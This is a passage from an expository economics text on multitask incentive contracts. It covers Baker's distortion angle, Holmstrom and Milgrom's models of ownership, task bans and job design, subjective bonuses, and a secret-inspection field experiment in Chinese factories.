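The saleswoman in the one-task example had rσ² = 0.25 and a best bonus rate of 0.8. If she also has a second task with an equally noisy measure, the best rate on both tasks falls to 0.67. If rσ² for the second measure is 4 instead, the best rate falls to 0.19. The rate approaches zero only as the second measure becomes completely uninformative.

Other models without risk aversion also produce weak but nonzero incentives. In *Multifaceted transactions, Incentives, and Organizational Form* (Barzel and Habib, 2014), a risk-neutral manager divides a fixed budget between a safe general investment and specialized ones that pay more on average but tie up the shareholders' costly capital. He would invest too much in the specialized projects if he kept the whole return, because he does not pay for the capital, and nothing in them if he kept none of it, because evaluating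 them takes effort. The best share is in between, and in the basic version of the model it leads him to invest exactly as the shareholders want.

The homeowner can remove incentive pay entirely because her contractor will do both tasks for a flat wage if she asks him to. A contractor who had no reason to work on the measured task unless it paid would be in the manager's position.

### How easily the best contract fails

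The flat wage in Proposition 1 would still be best if the homeowner came to value punctuality ten times as much, so long as the job remained worthless without care. But it is very sensitive to the contractor's tastes, since a small change in them moves all his effort from one task to the other. Both results follow from perfect substitutability, because an agent who doesn't mind how he divides his time has no reason to keep to a particular division.

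Bond and Gomes (2009), in *Multitask principal-agent problems*, find a related weakness in a different class of models, such as those of a manager who oversees several projects. The best incentive schemes in these models are generally fragile, meaning that small changes in the underlying conditions can make the agent's effort collapse. Effort also becomes too concentrated on some tasks, which results in too little risk-taking. Their result holds whether the tasks are complements or substitutes, so this sensitivity is not limited to the home contractor. This gives an employer some reason to be wary of fine-tuning a contract to a model's exact numbers, whether the contract pays a bonus or a flat wage.

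### When competition for talent pushes bonuses up

An employer may know the best bonus and still be unable to keep to it. *Bonus Culture* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2016) studies firms whose workers each do a measured task, such as making sales or trading profits, and an unmeasured one, such as managing risk or helping colleagues. Only conscience motivates workers to do the unmeasured task. If firms can see how talented each worker is, they all set a fairly low bonus that balances the two tasks, and competition between them affects only salaries.

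When firms cannot observe talent, they use bonuses to attract talented workers. A talented worker produces more measured output than an ordinary worker for the same effort, and so gains more from a high bonus rate. Firms compete by offering a contract that talented workers prefer, with the bonus raised and the salary lowered just enough that ordinary workers refuse it.

In the teacher example, with k = 0.5 and no risk, the best bonus was 0.5. Now suppose one teacher in three is talented and, at any level of effort, adds half a unit more to measured results than the others do. In Bénabou and Tirole's version of the model with quadratic costs, perfectly competitive schools pay the talented teachers a bonus of 0.84. Those teachers' effort on the unmeasured task falls from 0.33 to 0.10, while the others keep their bonus of 0.5 and work as before.

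A single employer errs in the other direction, paying talented teachers a bonus of 0.5 but ordinary ones only 0.31. The lower bonus makes the ordinary contract less tempting to talented teachers, so the employer can pay them less. Averaged over all teachers, competition reduces surplus by 0.026 units in this example, and a single employer reduces it by 0.016. In Bénabou and Tirole's model, surplus is highest at an intermediate degree of competition. Competition would not reduce surplus if every task were measured.

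There is evidence that competition leads to larger bonuses, the first step of this argument. Bénabou and Tirole cite work by Vicente Cuñat and Maria Guadalupe on two episodes of deregulation in American banking and finance, after which variable pay rose and fixed pay fell. They also quote Sandy Weill, a former head of Citigroup, who told the official inquiry into the financial crisis that firms copied one another's pay for fear of losing employees. This evidence does not show whether the new bonuses were too high. The same model predicts that competition also raises bonuses that a dominant employer had kept too low, which is an improvement. A researcher would have to know what happened to the unmeasured work to distinguish that kind of rise from a harmful one.

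If bonuses are too high, a legal cap set at the best bonus rate restores the efficient outcome in the model, because firms can no longer outbid each other with higher bonuses. This works only if firms have no other way to attract talent. They might instead offer permission to take outside work or easier terms for quitting, and Bénabou and Tirole show that when such perks are wasteful enough, the cap does more harm than the bonuses did.

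## Baker's measure of distortion

In the cases so far, a bonus does harm by drawing effort away from a task that nobody can measure. George Baker, an economist at Harvard Business School, showed that an employer may have reason to pay a low bonus simply because the performance measure rewards the wrong kinds of effort, even if tasks do not compete for effort and the agent does not mind risk.

### Effort at the wrong time

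Baker's *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (1992) starts with an agent who signs a contract, then learns the circumstances before deciding how hard to work. A furniture salesman on commission, for example, finds out each morning whether the shop is full of bargain hunters or of people furnishing a new house. Each unit of his effort adds f to the employer's benefit and g to measured performance, here his sales revenue, and both numbers vary from day to day.

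If effort costs him ½t², he works up to t = bg, which means he works hardest when effort brings in the most revenue. The average surplus is then b times the average of fg, minus ½b² times the average of g². The best bonus rate is the average of fg divided by the average of g². If f and g both average 1, this becomes

b = (1 + cov(f, g)) / (1 + var(g)),

where cov(f, g) is the covariance, which is positive if effort tends to be most valuable on the days when it raises revenue most.

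Suppose g is 1.5 on half the days, when there is a clearance sale, and 0.5 on the rest. If profit follows revenue exactly, f equals g and the best commission is 1. If a unit of effort is worth 1 every day, the best commission falls to 0.8, because the salesman still works harder on clearance days and, with rising marginal cost, uneven effort costs more than the same total effort spread evenly. If clearance sales bring in little profit, so that f is 0.5 on those days and 1.5 on the others, the best commission is 0.6. He still works three times as hard on clearance days, and the contract captures only 36 per cent of the surplus the employer could get by directing his effort herself.

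She could instead pay the salesman by the hour. An hour counts the same on any day, so g is always 1 and the best rate is 1. He then works equally hard on all days. Hourly pay captures 80 per cent of the possible surplus when clearance sales are unprofitable, more than twice as much as the commission, but the commission captures all of it when profit follows revenue. Kaarbøe and Olsen (2006), in *Distorted Performance Measures and Dynamic Incentives*, list the choice between paying for inputs and paying for outputs among the puzzles that Baker thought distortion could help explain.

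### Distortion as an angle

Treating effort on clearance days and effort on ordinary days as two tasks leads to a more general model. In *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, Baker (2002) describes a performance measure in a multitask model by its distortion and its risk. Gibbons gives a compact version without risk.

Let f = (f₁, f₂) list what a unit of effort on each task adds to the benefit, and g = (g₁, g₂) what it adds to measured performance. The benefit is f·t = f₁t₁ + f₂t₂, and measured performance is g·t plus luck. The employer cannot write a contract on the benefit itself. Effort costs ½t₁² + ½t₂², with no cross term, so neither task makes the other harder. The derivation then takes three steps:

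- The agent sets the marginal cost of each task equal to what it pays, so t₁ = bg₁ and t₂ = bg₂.
- Total surplus is b(f·g) − ½b²|g|², where |g| is the length of g, √(g₁² + g₂²).
- The bonus rate that maximizes this is b = f·g/|g|².

Since f·g equals |f||g|cos θ, where θ is the angle between f and g drawn as arrows, the result can be written as

b = (|f|/|g|) cos θ.

The angle θ is the distortion. At 0 degrees, the tasks have the same relative weights in the measure and the benefit. At 90 degrees, effort aimed at raising the measure has no net effect on the benefit.

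The ratio |f|/|g| only adjusts for scale. If a shop records sales in cents instead of dollars, |g| becomes a hundred times as large, the best b falls to a hundredth of its old value, and the agent works as before. A small bonus rate is therefore little evidence of weak incentives unless one knows the units of the measure.

If the employer could dictate effort, she would choose t = f and get a surplus of ½|f|². Any other effort t reduces the surplus by half the squared distance between t and f. The bonus rate can move the agent's effort only along the line through the origin and g, so her best choice is the point on that line nearest to f, at a distance of |f| sin θ. The surplus there is ½|f|²cos²θ, so the best contract captures a share cos²θ of the maximum surplus. Budde (2006), in *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks*, prefers the squared cosine to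 Baker's plain cosine because it gives this share directly.

The table takes f and g of equal length, so that b = 1 would be right for a measure without distortion.

| Distortion θ | Best bonus rate b | Share of possible surplus at the best b | Share at b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 0.97 | 93% | 93% |
| 30° | 0.87 | 75% | 73% |
| 45° | 0.71 | 50% | 41% |
| 60° | 0.50 | 25% | 0% |
| 80° | 0.17 | 3% | −65% |

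An employer who ignores a small distortion loses very little. If the distortion is 60 degrees, ignoring it loses her everything she could have gained from a bonus, and at larger angles she would do better to pay no bonus than to ignore it.

### Omitted work and rewarded waste

Two different faults in a measure can produce the same angle. Suppose a school district values basic skills and reasoning equally, so f = (1, 1), but its test covers only basic skills, so g = (1, 0). The angle between f and g is 45 degrees, and the best bonus is 1, the full value of the measured work. The teacher puts one unit of effort into basic skills and adds none to reasoning. The district gets half the possible surplus, but a lower bonus would not help, because effort on basic skills takes nothing away from reasoning in this model.

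Now suppose the two tasks are teaching and coaching pupils in test technique. Only teaching is valuable, so f = (1, 0), but both raise scores equally, so g = (1, 1). The angle is again 45 degrees and the district again gets half of the possible surplus, but the best bonus is only ½ because a higher bonus rate now increases coaching as much as teaching. Coaching is tiring, and the district pays for that effort through the salary, which must be high enough to make the whole job worth taking.

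When costs are separable, rewarding useless actions therefore lowers the best bonus, but leaving a task out of the measure does not by itself do so. The effect grows quickly with how much the useless actions raise the measure. If an hour of coaching raises scores three times as much as an hour of teaching, the best bonus falls to 0.1. At a bonus of 1, the teacher would give three units of effort to coaching and one to teaching, which would cost 5 in total and produce a benefit of 1.

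This may explain why some organizations collect a performance measure but do not base pay on it. In an example that Kaarbøe and Olsen take from Baker, a school system gives standardized tests but does not use the scores to motivate teachers. The scores are informative as long as teachers have no reason to raise them by means other than better teaching, and they become less informative once pay depends on them.

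Some rewarded actions harm the firm. Gibbons describes how salespeople at Dun & Bradstreet, a credit-report company, earned no commission unless a customer bought a larger subscription than the year before. In 1989 the company faced lawsuits alleging that its salespeople had overstated customers' past usage to sell them larger subscriptions. If honest selling and deceit raise subscriptions equally, and deceit costs the company as much as honest selling earns it, then f = (1, −1) and g = (1, 1). The angle between them is 90 degrees, and the best commission is zero. If deceit costs the company more than honest selling earns it, the formula gives a negative commission, so in practice the company should again pay none.

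If no actions are harmful, a flat wage is rarely optimal in Baker's model. When all the entries in f and g are zero or positive, f·g is zero only if no valuable task raises the measure.

### Why correlation is a poor guide

Gibbons credits Baker with clarifying that a measure can be a poor basis for pay even if it has moved with the employer's benefit in the past. He gives the example of a division's accounting earnings and the firm's share price, which may be highly correlated because both rise and fall with the business cycle. But earnings reflect only actions that produce results soon, so a manager paid on earnings will neglect actions whose benefits come later.

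The correlation between a performance measure and the employer's benefit can be a poor guide to whether the measure is a good basis for pay. Suppose only the first task affects the benefit, f = (1, 0), only the second affects the measure, g = (0, 1), and the same luck affects both. Under a fixed contract, the agent's effort does not change from month to month, so all the variation comes from luck and the benefit and the measure are perfectly correlated, yet the measure is worthless as a basis for pay. Now let g equal f, but let the luck in the measure be unrelated to the luck in the benefit. The correlation under a fixed contract is then zero, but if the agent is risk-neutral, a bonus on this measure achieves everything the employer wants.

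A better test is to change the bonus slightly and see what happens to both. Suppose a small rise in b adds ΔB to the benefit and Δx to measured performance. The agent has already set the marginal cost of each task equal to what it pays, so his extra effort costs him about b·Δx. Surplus therefore rises as long as ΔB exceeds b·Δx, and at the best bonus rate

b = ΔB/Δx.

With the coachable test, a rise of 0.1 in the bonus adds 0.1 units of teaching and 0.1 of coaching. The benefit rises by 0.1 and scores by 0.2, so the best bonus is ½. The district has to observe the benefit, perhaps through a one-off study, but it does not need to know f, g or the teacher's costs.

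This condition applies whether or not costs are quadratic or include a cross term, as long as efforts change smoothly. The home contractor's efforts jump as soon as there is any bonus, so comparing nearby rates can still be misleading in that case.

### Adding risk

If the agent is averse to risk, the risk premium ½rb²σ² comes off the surplus as it did in the one-task model, and the best bonus rate becomes

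b = f·g / (|g|² + rσ²).

Gerald Feltham and Jim Xie had derived this result in 1994, in a paper on the congruity of performance measures, as accounting researchers call their alignment with the principal's objective. Budde shows that the share of the possible surplus then splits into two factors,

cos²θ × 1/(1 + rσ²/|g|²),

one for distortion and one for risk. Gibbons concludes that alignment matters more than noise, but he has assumed a risk-neutral agent, for whom the risk factor is always 1. With a risk-averse agent, either factor can be the more important. An undistorted measure with rσ² three times |g|² captures 25 per cent of the possible surplus, exactly as much as a noiseless measure with a distortion of 60 degrees.

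Risk also changes the effect of scale. Kaarbøe and Olsen point out that, with the angle and the noise held fixed, the best bonus rate first rises with |g| and then falls. For a single task worth 1 per unit of effort, with rσ² = 1, the best bonus is 0.4 if g is 0.5, 0.5 if g is 1, and 0.4 again if g is 2. Although the bonus is 0.4 in both the first and last cases, the agent gives only 0.2 units of effort when g is 0.5, because effort has little effect on the measure, and 0.8 units when g is 2.

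### One formula for both theories

Gibbons notes that his cost function rules out the potentially important case in which tasks compete for the agent's attention. We can include this case by returning to the teacher in the earlier worked example, whose cost contains the cross term k·t₁t₂ and who does some of each task without a bonus. We ignore risk and set f = (1, 1) and g = (1, 0), where g represents the test that leaves out reasoning.

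When there is no risk, the best bonus is b = 1 − k, as before. If the district could dictate effort, it could improve on the flat wage by 1/(1 + k). The best contract achieves (1 − k)/2 of that improvement. When k = 0, this is the 50 per cent that corresponds to an angle of 45 degrees.

| k | Best bonus rate b | Possible gain over a flat wage | Share of it achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1.5 | 2.00 | 75% |
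| 0 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 25% |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.56 | 10% |

On the coachable test, by contrast, where f = (1, 0) and g = (1, 1), a bonus raises teaching and coaching by equal amounts whatever k is. Half of each additional point therefore always comes from coaching, which has no value, and the best bonus is always ½.

The general formula for any number of tasks is

b = f·K⁻¹g / (g·K⁻¹g + rσ²),

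where K is the matrix of second derivatives of C, whose inverse again turns a change in the bonus into changes in effort. With K equal to the identity matrix, this is Baker's formula with the risk term. With f = (B₁, B₂) and g = (1, 0), it is the formula that Holmstrom and Milgrom give for one measured and one unmeasured task.

The two theories therefore give different reasons why ΔB can fall short of Δx. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory, the test can measure basic skills perfectly, and each point can be worth what it appears to be worth, but the teacher teaches less reasoning to earn it. This requires a positive cross term in the cost function and a teacher who would have taught some reasoning without pay. In Baker's theory, some of the measured performance is worth less than the formula pays for it, even if the bonus displaces no other work, and costs need only be convex.

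This also explains why the theories differ over flat wages. Holmstrom and Milgrom can account for them even where the measure is good. If a measure captures something valuable and rewards nothing harmful, Baker's distortion alone can make the best bonus small, often very small, but not zero.

The remedies also differ. In Baker's theory, a test that is harder to coach for would raise the optimal bonus. It would not stop basic skills and reasoning from competing for teachers' effort. To address that, the district would have to measure reasoning too or accept a weaker bonus.

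Real tests probably have both faults. Suppose the teacher can work on basic skills, reasoning and coaching, with f = (1, 1, 0) and g = (1, 0, 1), and let k be 0.5 between basic skills and reasoning and zero otherwise. The best bonus would be 0.5 with either competition or coaching alone, but it is 0.29 with both.

### When some tasks are harder than others

The angle between f and g has a simple meaning only because, under Baker's cost function, all tasks are equally costly and independent. Budde gives an example in which f and g are the same as in the coachable test, but the two actions are complements, with a cross term equivalent to k = −0.5. The angle is still 45 degrees, which suggests a share of 50 per cent, yet the best contract without risk captures 75 per cent. The useless action makes the useful one easier, so even an employer who could dictate effort would want some effort spent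 on the useless action.

Budde attributes the result to the angle between the efforts the employer wants and those she gets. This is correct only if one measures the angle in a geometry weighted by the cost matrix. The ideal efforts in the example are in the ratio 2 to 1 and the actual efforts are equal, so the squared cosine of the ordinary angle between them is 0.9, not 0.75. Budde also shows that one can always redefine the tasks so that costs become separable and the original cosine works again. But the redefined tasks need not be things anyone could ask an agent to do. In the example, one of them is proportional to the difference between the two efforts.

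Schnedler (2006), in *Task Difficulty, Performance Measure Characteristics, and the Trade-Off*, makes a more damaging objection to choosing between measures by their distortion. Schnedler proves that an undistorted measure is generally better than an equally precise distorted one only if all tasks are equally costly and independent. Precision here means the ratio of |g|² to the variance of the luck.

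Suppose two tasks are equally valuable, but marginal cost rises nine times as fast on the hard task as on the easy one. Let rσ² = 2 throughout. An undistorted measure, g = (1, 1), yields 36 per cent of the possible surplus, while a measure of the same length that records only the easy task yields 45 per cent. The best measure of this length puts five times as much weight on the easy task as on the hard one and yields 46 per cent.

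A bonus on the hard task exposes the agent to risk but produces little effort. A measure concentrated on the easy task produces more effort for the same risk, which here outweighs the worse division of effort. If the agent is risk-neutral, this advantage disappears, and the undistorted measure captures all of the possible surplus while the measure of the easy task captures 90 per cent.

The formula for the best bonus on a given measure still holds under Schnedler's result, provided that it includes the cost matrix. Undistorted measures are again the best among equally precise ones if one defines precision as g·K⁻¹g/σ². But to calculate that precision, an employer would need to know how hard the agent finds each task, and Schnedler points out that the agent has good reason to misrepresent that difficulty.

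The way an agent divides his time can also mislead an employer. Thiele (2007), in *Task-Specific Abilities in Multi-Task Agency Relations*, distinguishes distortion in the measure from distortion in effort. Suppose a district values basic skills and reasoning equally but its test gives basic skills twice the weight. A teacher who finds basic skills twice as hard to teach will divide her effort evenly between the two subjects. Given her abilities, the district would do better if she spent twice as much effort on reasoning as on basic skills, even though it values them equally. The best bonus for her is 0.67, compared with 0.6 for a teacher with the same job and test who finds both equally easy to teach.

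An employer can therefore also choose an agent to suit the measure. Thiele finds that the type of agent a principal prefers depends on the tasks and on the measures available. Chaigneau, Edmans and Sahuguet (2026), in *The Value of Non-Value-Maximizing Managers*, apply a related idea to companies that pursue both profit and social impact. They show that when impact is harder to measure than profit, it may be better to appoint a manager who is biased towards impact than to follow the usual advice and appoint one who shares the investors' preferences.

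### More than one measure, and more than pay

Feltham and Xie also allowed for several measures, and a measure that is useless alone can be valuable when combined with others. Suppose the district with the coachable test can also record the hours spent on practice papers. Those hours have no value, so a bonus on them would achieve nothing. But if the district pays 1 for each point on the test and deducts 1 for each unit of coaching, the teacher gains only from teaching. When there is no risk, the district then gets all of the possible surplus instead of half.

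Thiele shows that a principal can always correct the division of effort in this way if she has at least as many independent measures as tasks. With a risk-averse agent, though, a full correction is worthwhile only in special cases. If rσ² = 1 for both measures and their errors are uncorrelated, the best contract pays 0.4 for each point and deducts only 0.2 for each unit of coaching. The district tolerates some coaching because a larger deduction would expose the teacher to too much risk from errors in the record. The second measure still raises the best bonus rate on the test from 0.33 to 0.4.

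All these formulas assume that the agent cares about the measure only because the contract pays for it. Kaarbøe and Olsen object that teachers may teach to the test even when no bonus depends on it, because good results suggest talent and can lead to a higher salary or better classes later. In that case, setting b to zero does not remove the incentive to teach to the test.

In their two-period model, the best bonus can even rise with distortion. Suppose a school judges a teacher's talent partly by something it can see but cannot write into a contract, such as how polished her lessons are. If polish is part of good teaching, her wish to impress the school produces useful effort, and the school can pay a lower bonus. If polish is worthless, the same wish produces effort of no value, and the school has to keep the bonus high to get the effort it wants.

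Kaarbøe and Olsen use the same reasoning to explain why organizations sometimes promote people by rigid rules. An employer who commits to promoting whoever has the best verified results ignores other information about talent, so she will sometimes promote the less able candidate. But employees then have less reason to put effort into impressing her in ways that don't help the organization.

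## Other ways to protect unmeasured work

The flat wage in the home-contractor model is the best contract for a job whose tasks, tools and rules are already fixed, but an employer can often change those too. Holmstrom and Milgrom also study who owns the equipment, what else the agent may do, and which tasks make up a job. Later work added bonuses based on a supervisor's judgement and pay formulas the agent cannot predict.

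### Ownership

In Williamson's example, a manager runs the machines hard once he no longer owns them. Suppose he divides his effort between production, which brings in receipts, and upkeep, which raises the value of the machines. The accounts record the receipts, but nobody measures the machines' value well, because accountants mostly write equipment down on a fixed schedule. Suppose also that the two tasks are perfect substitutes and that the manager does some work willingly.

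If the firm owns the machines, the worker is in the home contractor's position, so the firm pays him a flat wage and asks him to do both tasks. If he owns the machines, he keeps whatever his upkeep adds to their value, so without a bonus on receipts he would maintain them and produce nothing. The firm therefore needs to pay him a strong bonus to get him to produce. According to Proposition 2 of the 1991 paper, if both tasks are worth having done, the best contract for an employee has b = 0, while a contractor who owns the asset gets b above zero whenever contracting is the better arrangement.

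The drawback of ownership is risk. An owner bears random shocks to the machines' value whatever his bonus rate, and shocks to receipts as well, while an employee on a flat wage bears neither. In the table, receipts are √t₁, upkeep adds √t₂ to the machines' value, and the worker's cost of effort is ½(T − 1)², as in the home-contractor example. The first two columns give the variance of each shock multiplied by the worker's risk aversion r.

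| Risk in receipts | Risk in machine value | Best b if he owns the machines | Surplus if he owns them | Surplus if the firm owns them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.61 | 1.41 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.77 | 1.43 | 1.41 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.77 | 1.33 | 1.41 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.58 | 1.35 | 1.41 |

Noisier receipts favour employment, even though an employee's pay does not depend on receipts. A worker who owns the machines needs a bonus on receipts to balance his interest in the machines, and noise makes that bonus more expensive.

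Ownership protects only the unmeasured work whose results stay with the asset. Holmstrom and Milgrom consider a third task that benefits the principal alone, such as promoting a manufacturer's new products when the agent is a salesperson. An independent agent will spend no time on it, so the more this task matters, the stronger the case for employment and a flat wage.

### Forbidding side activities

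Holmstrom and Milgrom also model an employee who has one main task, which the employer measures with some noise, and several personal activities that benefit only her. They assume that the employer can ban a personal activity more easily than ration it. For example, an office can enforce a ban on personal calls but would struggle to limit them to 2 per cent of working hours.

Suppose an hour on the main task is worth 1 and earns the employee a bonus of b. She works until another hour would cost her b, so her total hours depend on the bonus rate and not on which personal tasks she is allowed to do. She spends time on a permitted personal task until another hour of it is worth only b to her, and all of that time comes out of the main task. The employer should therefore permit a personal task if it is worth more than 1 an hour to her, on average, over the time she would spend on it. The employer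 shares in the gain because the employee will accept a lower salary in return for permission.

Suppose the bonus rate b is 0.5, and calls home are worth 2 an hour to her for the first half-hour and nothing after that. She spends half an hour on them, which is worth 1 to her and costs the employer 0.5, so the employer should allow them. Running an online shop is worth the same for the first half-hour, and then 0.6 an hour for another four hours. Because 0.6 exceeds her bonus rate, she would spend four and a half hours on the shop, which would be worth 3.4 to her and cost the employer 4.5. The employer should ban the shop, even though the shop is worth at least as much to her as the calls for any given amount of time. At a bonus rate of 0.7, she would stop working on the shop after half an hour, and the employer could allow it.

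This is the logic of Proposition 3, under which the employer should permit more personal activities as b rises. Proposition 4 gives the best bonus rate,

b = 1/(1 + rσ²/R),

where R is the rise in main-task effort for each unit rise in b. If the employer permits nothing else, R is 1/C″ and this is the one-task formula. Each permitted activity makes R larger, because the employee can then take time from that activity as well as working longer. Freedom therefore justifies a higher bonus rate, and a higher bonus rate justifies more freedom.

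Suppose C″ = 1 and there is one personal activity, whose value starts at 1.5 an hour and falls by 1 with each further hour. The employer should permit it if b is above 0.5. The best policy is to permit it and set b at 0.8 when rσ² = 0.5, but to ban it and set b at 0.2 when rσ² = 4. If the employer lifted that ban and kept b at 0.2, the employee would spend 1.3 hours on the activity. To recover those 1.3 hours of work through pay, the employer would have to raise b to 0.85. The risk premium would then rise from 0.08 to about 1.45, which is more than the hours are worth.

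Holmstrom and Milgrom see the rigid rules of bureaucracies as a sensible response to work that is hard to measure. They also predict that people who work from home will have stronger performance pay, and think casual observation supports this.

Bans of this kind accompany weak incentives more often than they replace them. An employee on a flat wage would pursue each permitted activity until doing more of it was worth nothing to her, so an employer who pays a flat wage has the most reason to forbid activities. A ban removes the need for a low bonus only when it stops the activity that makes the measure misleading. On the coachable test, where coaching raises scores as much as teaching does, the best bonus was ½. If the school district could enforce a ban on coaching, the best bonus without risk would be 1, and the district would get all of the possible surplus instead of half. The district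 cannot ban teaching basic skills to protect the teaching of reasoning, because it wants both.

### Splitting the job

A teacher divides effort between basic skills and reasoning only because the same teacher is responsible for both. Suppose there are two classes and two teachers, each with the cost function ½(T − 1)². The benefit to each class is √t₁ + √t₂, and the test measures basic skills exactly. If each teacher teaches both subjects to one class, the district should pay both teachers a flat wage. Each class then gets half a unit of effort on each subject, and total surplus is 2.83.

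Now suppose one teacher teaches basic skills to both classes and the other teaches reasoning to both. The district can pay the first teacher a bonus of 0.57, which raises effort on basic skills to 0.78 units per class. The second teacher stays on the flat wage and, as before, puts half a unit of effort into reasoning for each class. Total surplus rises to 3.02.

Most tasks can be measured, but imperfectly. Holmstrom and Milgrom therefore study two identical workers and a large number of small tasks, each measured with its own noise. If the tasks are perfect substitutes, a worker will do all of them only if they all pay the same per unit of effort. So if the easily measured tasks in a job pay a high rate, the noisy ones must too, which exposes the worker to much more risk. By Proposition 6, the employer should give one worker the tasks whose measures are noisiest relative to the attention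 they need, and give the other worker the rest. The worker with the noisy tasks gets a lower bonus rate and a lighter workload, even though the two workers are identical.

The employer should also never make both workers responsible for the same task (Proposition 5). The reason is risk, rather than the usual objection that each worker will leave the task to the other. When a worker's pay depends on a task, random variation in the task's measure makes that pay uncertain, so sharing a task exposes both workers to this risk. The employer can get the same work done with less risk by dividing the shared tasks between them.

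Holmstrom and Milgrom acknowledge that their model exaggerates how freely an employer can divide tasks among workers. It leaves out reasons to keep workloads equal, and it assumes that luck in one task is independent of luck in another. A more basic limit is that some tasks are aspects of one act. A joiner hanging a door chooses both how fast and how carefully to work, and no manager can assign the speed to one joiner and the care to another. The same is true of much piece-rate work, where the worker can hurry at the expense of detail. In such cases, splitting the job does not weaken the argument for low bonuses.

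### Promised bonuses

A supervisor often knows who has been careful or helpful but could not prove it in court. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1993), in *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, analyse bonuses based on such judgements. Courts cannot enforce these bonuses, so a worker has reason to trust the promise only if the firm would lose more by breaking it than by paying.

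In their model, a worker either makes a contribution worth 1 in a given period or contributes nothing, and effort raises the chance of success. The firm promises a payment p for success. If it ever fails to pay, no worker will trust it again. It therefore keeps its promise only if

p ≤ Π(p)/i,

where Π(p) is its expected profit per period, i is the interest rate, and the right-hand side is the present value of the profits it would lose.

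In one numerical example, a firm facing an interest rate of 5 per cent can credibly promise the full value of a success, p = 1, and gets exactly the effort it wants. At 7 per cent it can credibly promise at most p = 0.89. At 10 per cent it cannot credibly promise even a small bonus, because a small bonus produces little effort and so leaves the firm with little to lose by breaking its promise.

A promised bonus can remove the need for weak incentives, but only while the relationship is profitable and both sides expect it to last. Gibbons reports that many bankers left the investment bank First Boston in the early 1990s after a second year of bonuses they considered too low. The new parent company, Credit Suisse, blamed the low bonuses on poor results. Gibbons says another possible reason is that the collapse of the junk-bond market had made the bankers less valuable, so the owner had less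 to lose by disappointing them.

A formal measure can undermine such promises or support them. In the same example, with an interest rate of 8 per cent and no formal measure, the firm can promise 0.69 and achieves 91 per cent of the possible gain from the worker's effort. If the firm then acquires a formal measure that could achieve 55 per cent by itself, it has less to lose by breaking its promise, because it could still employ people profitably using the formal measure. No promise is credible any more, so the firm achieves only the 55 per cent.

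The opposite happens when the formal measure is too poor to sustain a profitable business alone. At an interest rate of 9 per cent, no promised bonus is credible by itself, and a formal measure that could achieve only 20 per cent of the possible gain would not cover the worker's outside wage. Together, a formal bonus of 0.09 and a promised bonus of 0.56 achieve 85 per cent of the possible gain. The formal bonus makes the relationship slightly more valuable, which is enough to make the promised bonus credible, and the promised bonus adds far more value.

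Baker and colleagues find this combination at Lincoln Electric, a maker of welding equipment. About half of a worker's pay came from piece rates and the other half from a year-end bonus based on a supervisor's rating of qualities such as dependability, cooperation and the standard of the work. The bonuses together came to about twice the company's net income, so the company must have been strongly tempted to withhold them. Lincoln could offer strong incentives for quantity because the bonus strongly rewarded much of what piece rates leave out.

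A supervisor can also use judgement to correct a formal measure. In the earlier example, the furniture salesman's effort is worth 1 every day but raises revenue by 1.5 on clearance days and 0.5 on ordinary days, so the ideal commission is 0.67 on clearance days and 2 on ordinary days. If his manager can tell afterwards which kind of day it was, the shop can guarantee 0.67 in the contract and promise the other 1.33 on ordinary days. The salesman then has less to take on trust than if the whole commission were only promised.

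All this requires a supervisor who judges well. Baker and colleagues note that workers may concentrate on whatever they expect the supervisor to like, which makes a subjective rating a distorted measure too. Gibbons adds that the promise works less well when the worker cannot see what the supervisor's judgement is based on.

### Unpredictable reward weights

Ederer and colleagues propose choosing at random between two pay formulas. This suits an employer who can measure both tasks but does not know which one the agent finds easier. Suppose one task is 20 per cent harder for him than the other. The employer will pay 2 per unit for one task and nothing for the other, and a coin toss after the work is done decides which. If the agent's risk aversion, r, is 1, he puts 0.46 units of effort into the easier task and 0.37 into the harder one, because uneven effort would make his pay depend more on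 the toss. With r = 0.2, he puts in 0.66 and 0.21. If r is below about 0.1, he puts no effort into the harder task.

For the agent with r = 1, the toss adds very little risk, since his pay is nearly the same either way. The larger risk comes from basing all his pay on a single noisy measure. In this example, he bears about 2.4 times as much risk from noise as he would under a contract that paid both tasks equally and induced the same cost of effort. The employer can reduce this risk by making the two formulas more alike, but the agent then has less reason to balance his work.

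The scheme can work without the employer promising to toss a fair coin. Ederer and colleagues show that the agent behaves the same way if the employer picks the formula privately while he works, and that the employer does at least as well if she picks it after seeing the results.

Jeremy Bentham made a similar case in 1830 for keeping the content of civil service examinations secret, so that candidates would have to study the whole field. An employer can likewise measure and reward a few of a job's many tasks, chosen at random. This protects more work than she could afford to measure at once, as long as each task has some chance of being chosen.

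## Evidence from workplaces and experiments

The theory predicts that agents who get a stronger bonus for a measured task do less of the unmeasured work that competes with it, and that principals pay weaker bonuses where important work is hard to measure. Either prediction could hold without the other. A factory might keep paying a piece rate because its managers never notice the damage to quality, or it might pay salaries only because counting output is a nuisance.

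The first claim is hard to test because a researcher has to measure work that the employer does not measure. Workers who know they are being checked may take care for that reason alone.

### Secret inspections in Chinese factories

Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2015) avoided this problem in *Testing the Theory of Multitasking* by hiring inspectors in secret. They studied 126 workers in five factories in Fujian province, who did simple jobs such as packing GPS attachments and fitting parts into clocks. The factories recorded each worker's output, but they checked at most 5 per cent of the goods for quality and did not trace faults to the person responsible. The secret inspectors checked everything and counted each worker's defects hour by hour.

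After a baseline round, every worker worked two more rounds of about a day each. She received a letter offering a bonus for each unit she made above an hourly target in one round, and a letter that only thanked her for her hard work in the other. A random half of the workers had the bonus round first. The target averaged 24 per cent above normal output. In one session for which Hong and colleagues report earnings, the bonus came to about 40 per cent of a day's ordinary pay.

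Compared with the letter of thanks, the bonus raised output by 16 per cent and the defect rate by 72 per cent. These figures are differences in logarithms, and the second is hard to take literally. Workers made no defects in about a quarter of the hours, so the researchers had to add a tiny number to every defect rate before taking logarithms. The plain averages give a better idea of the size of the effect:

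| | Baseline | Letter of thanks | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers on a flat wage: units per hour | 67.8 | 89.4 | 117.1 |
| Workers on a flat wage: defect rate | 1.90% | 2.37% | 3.16% |
| Workers on a piece rate: units per hour | 568.1 | 575.5 | 594.7 |
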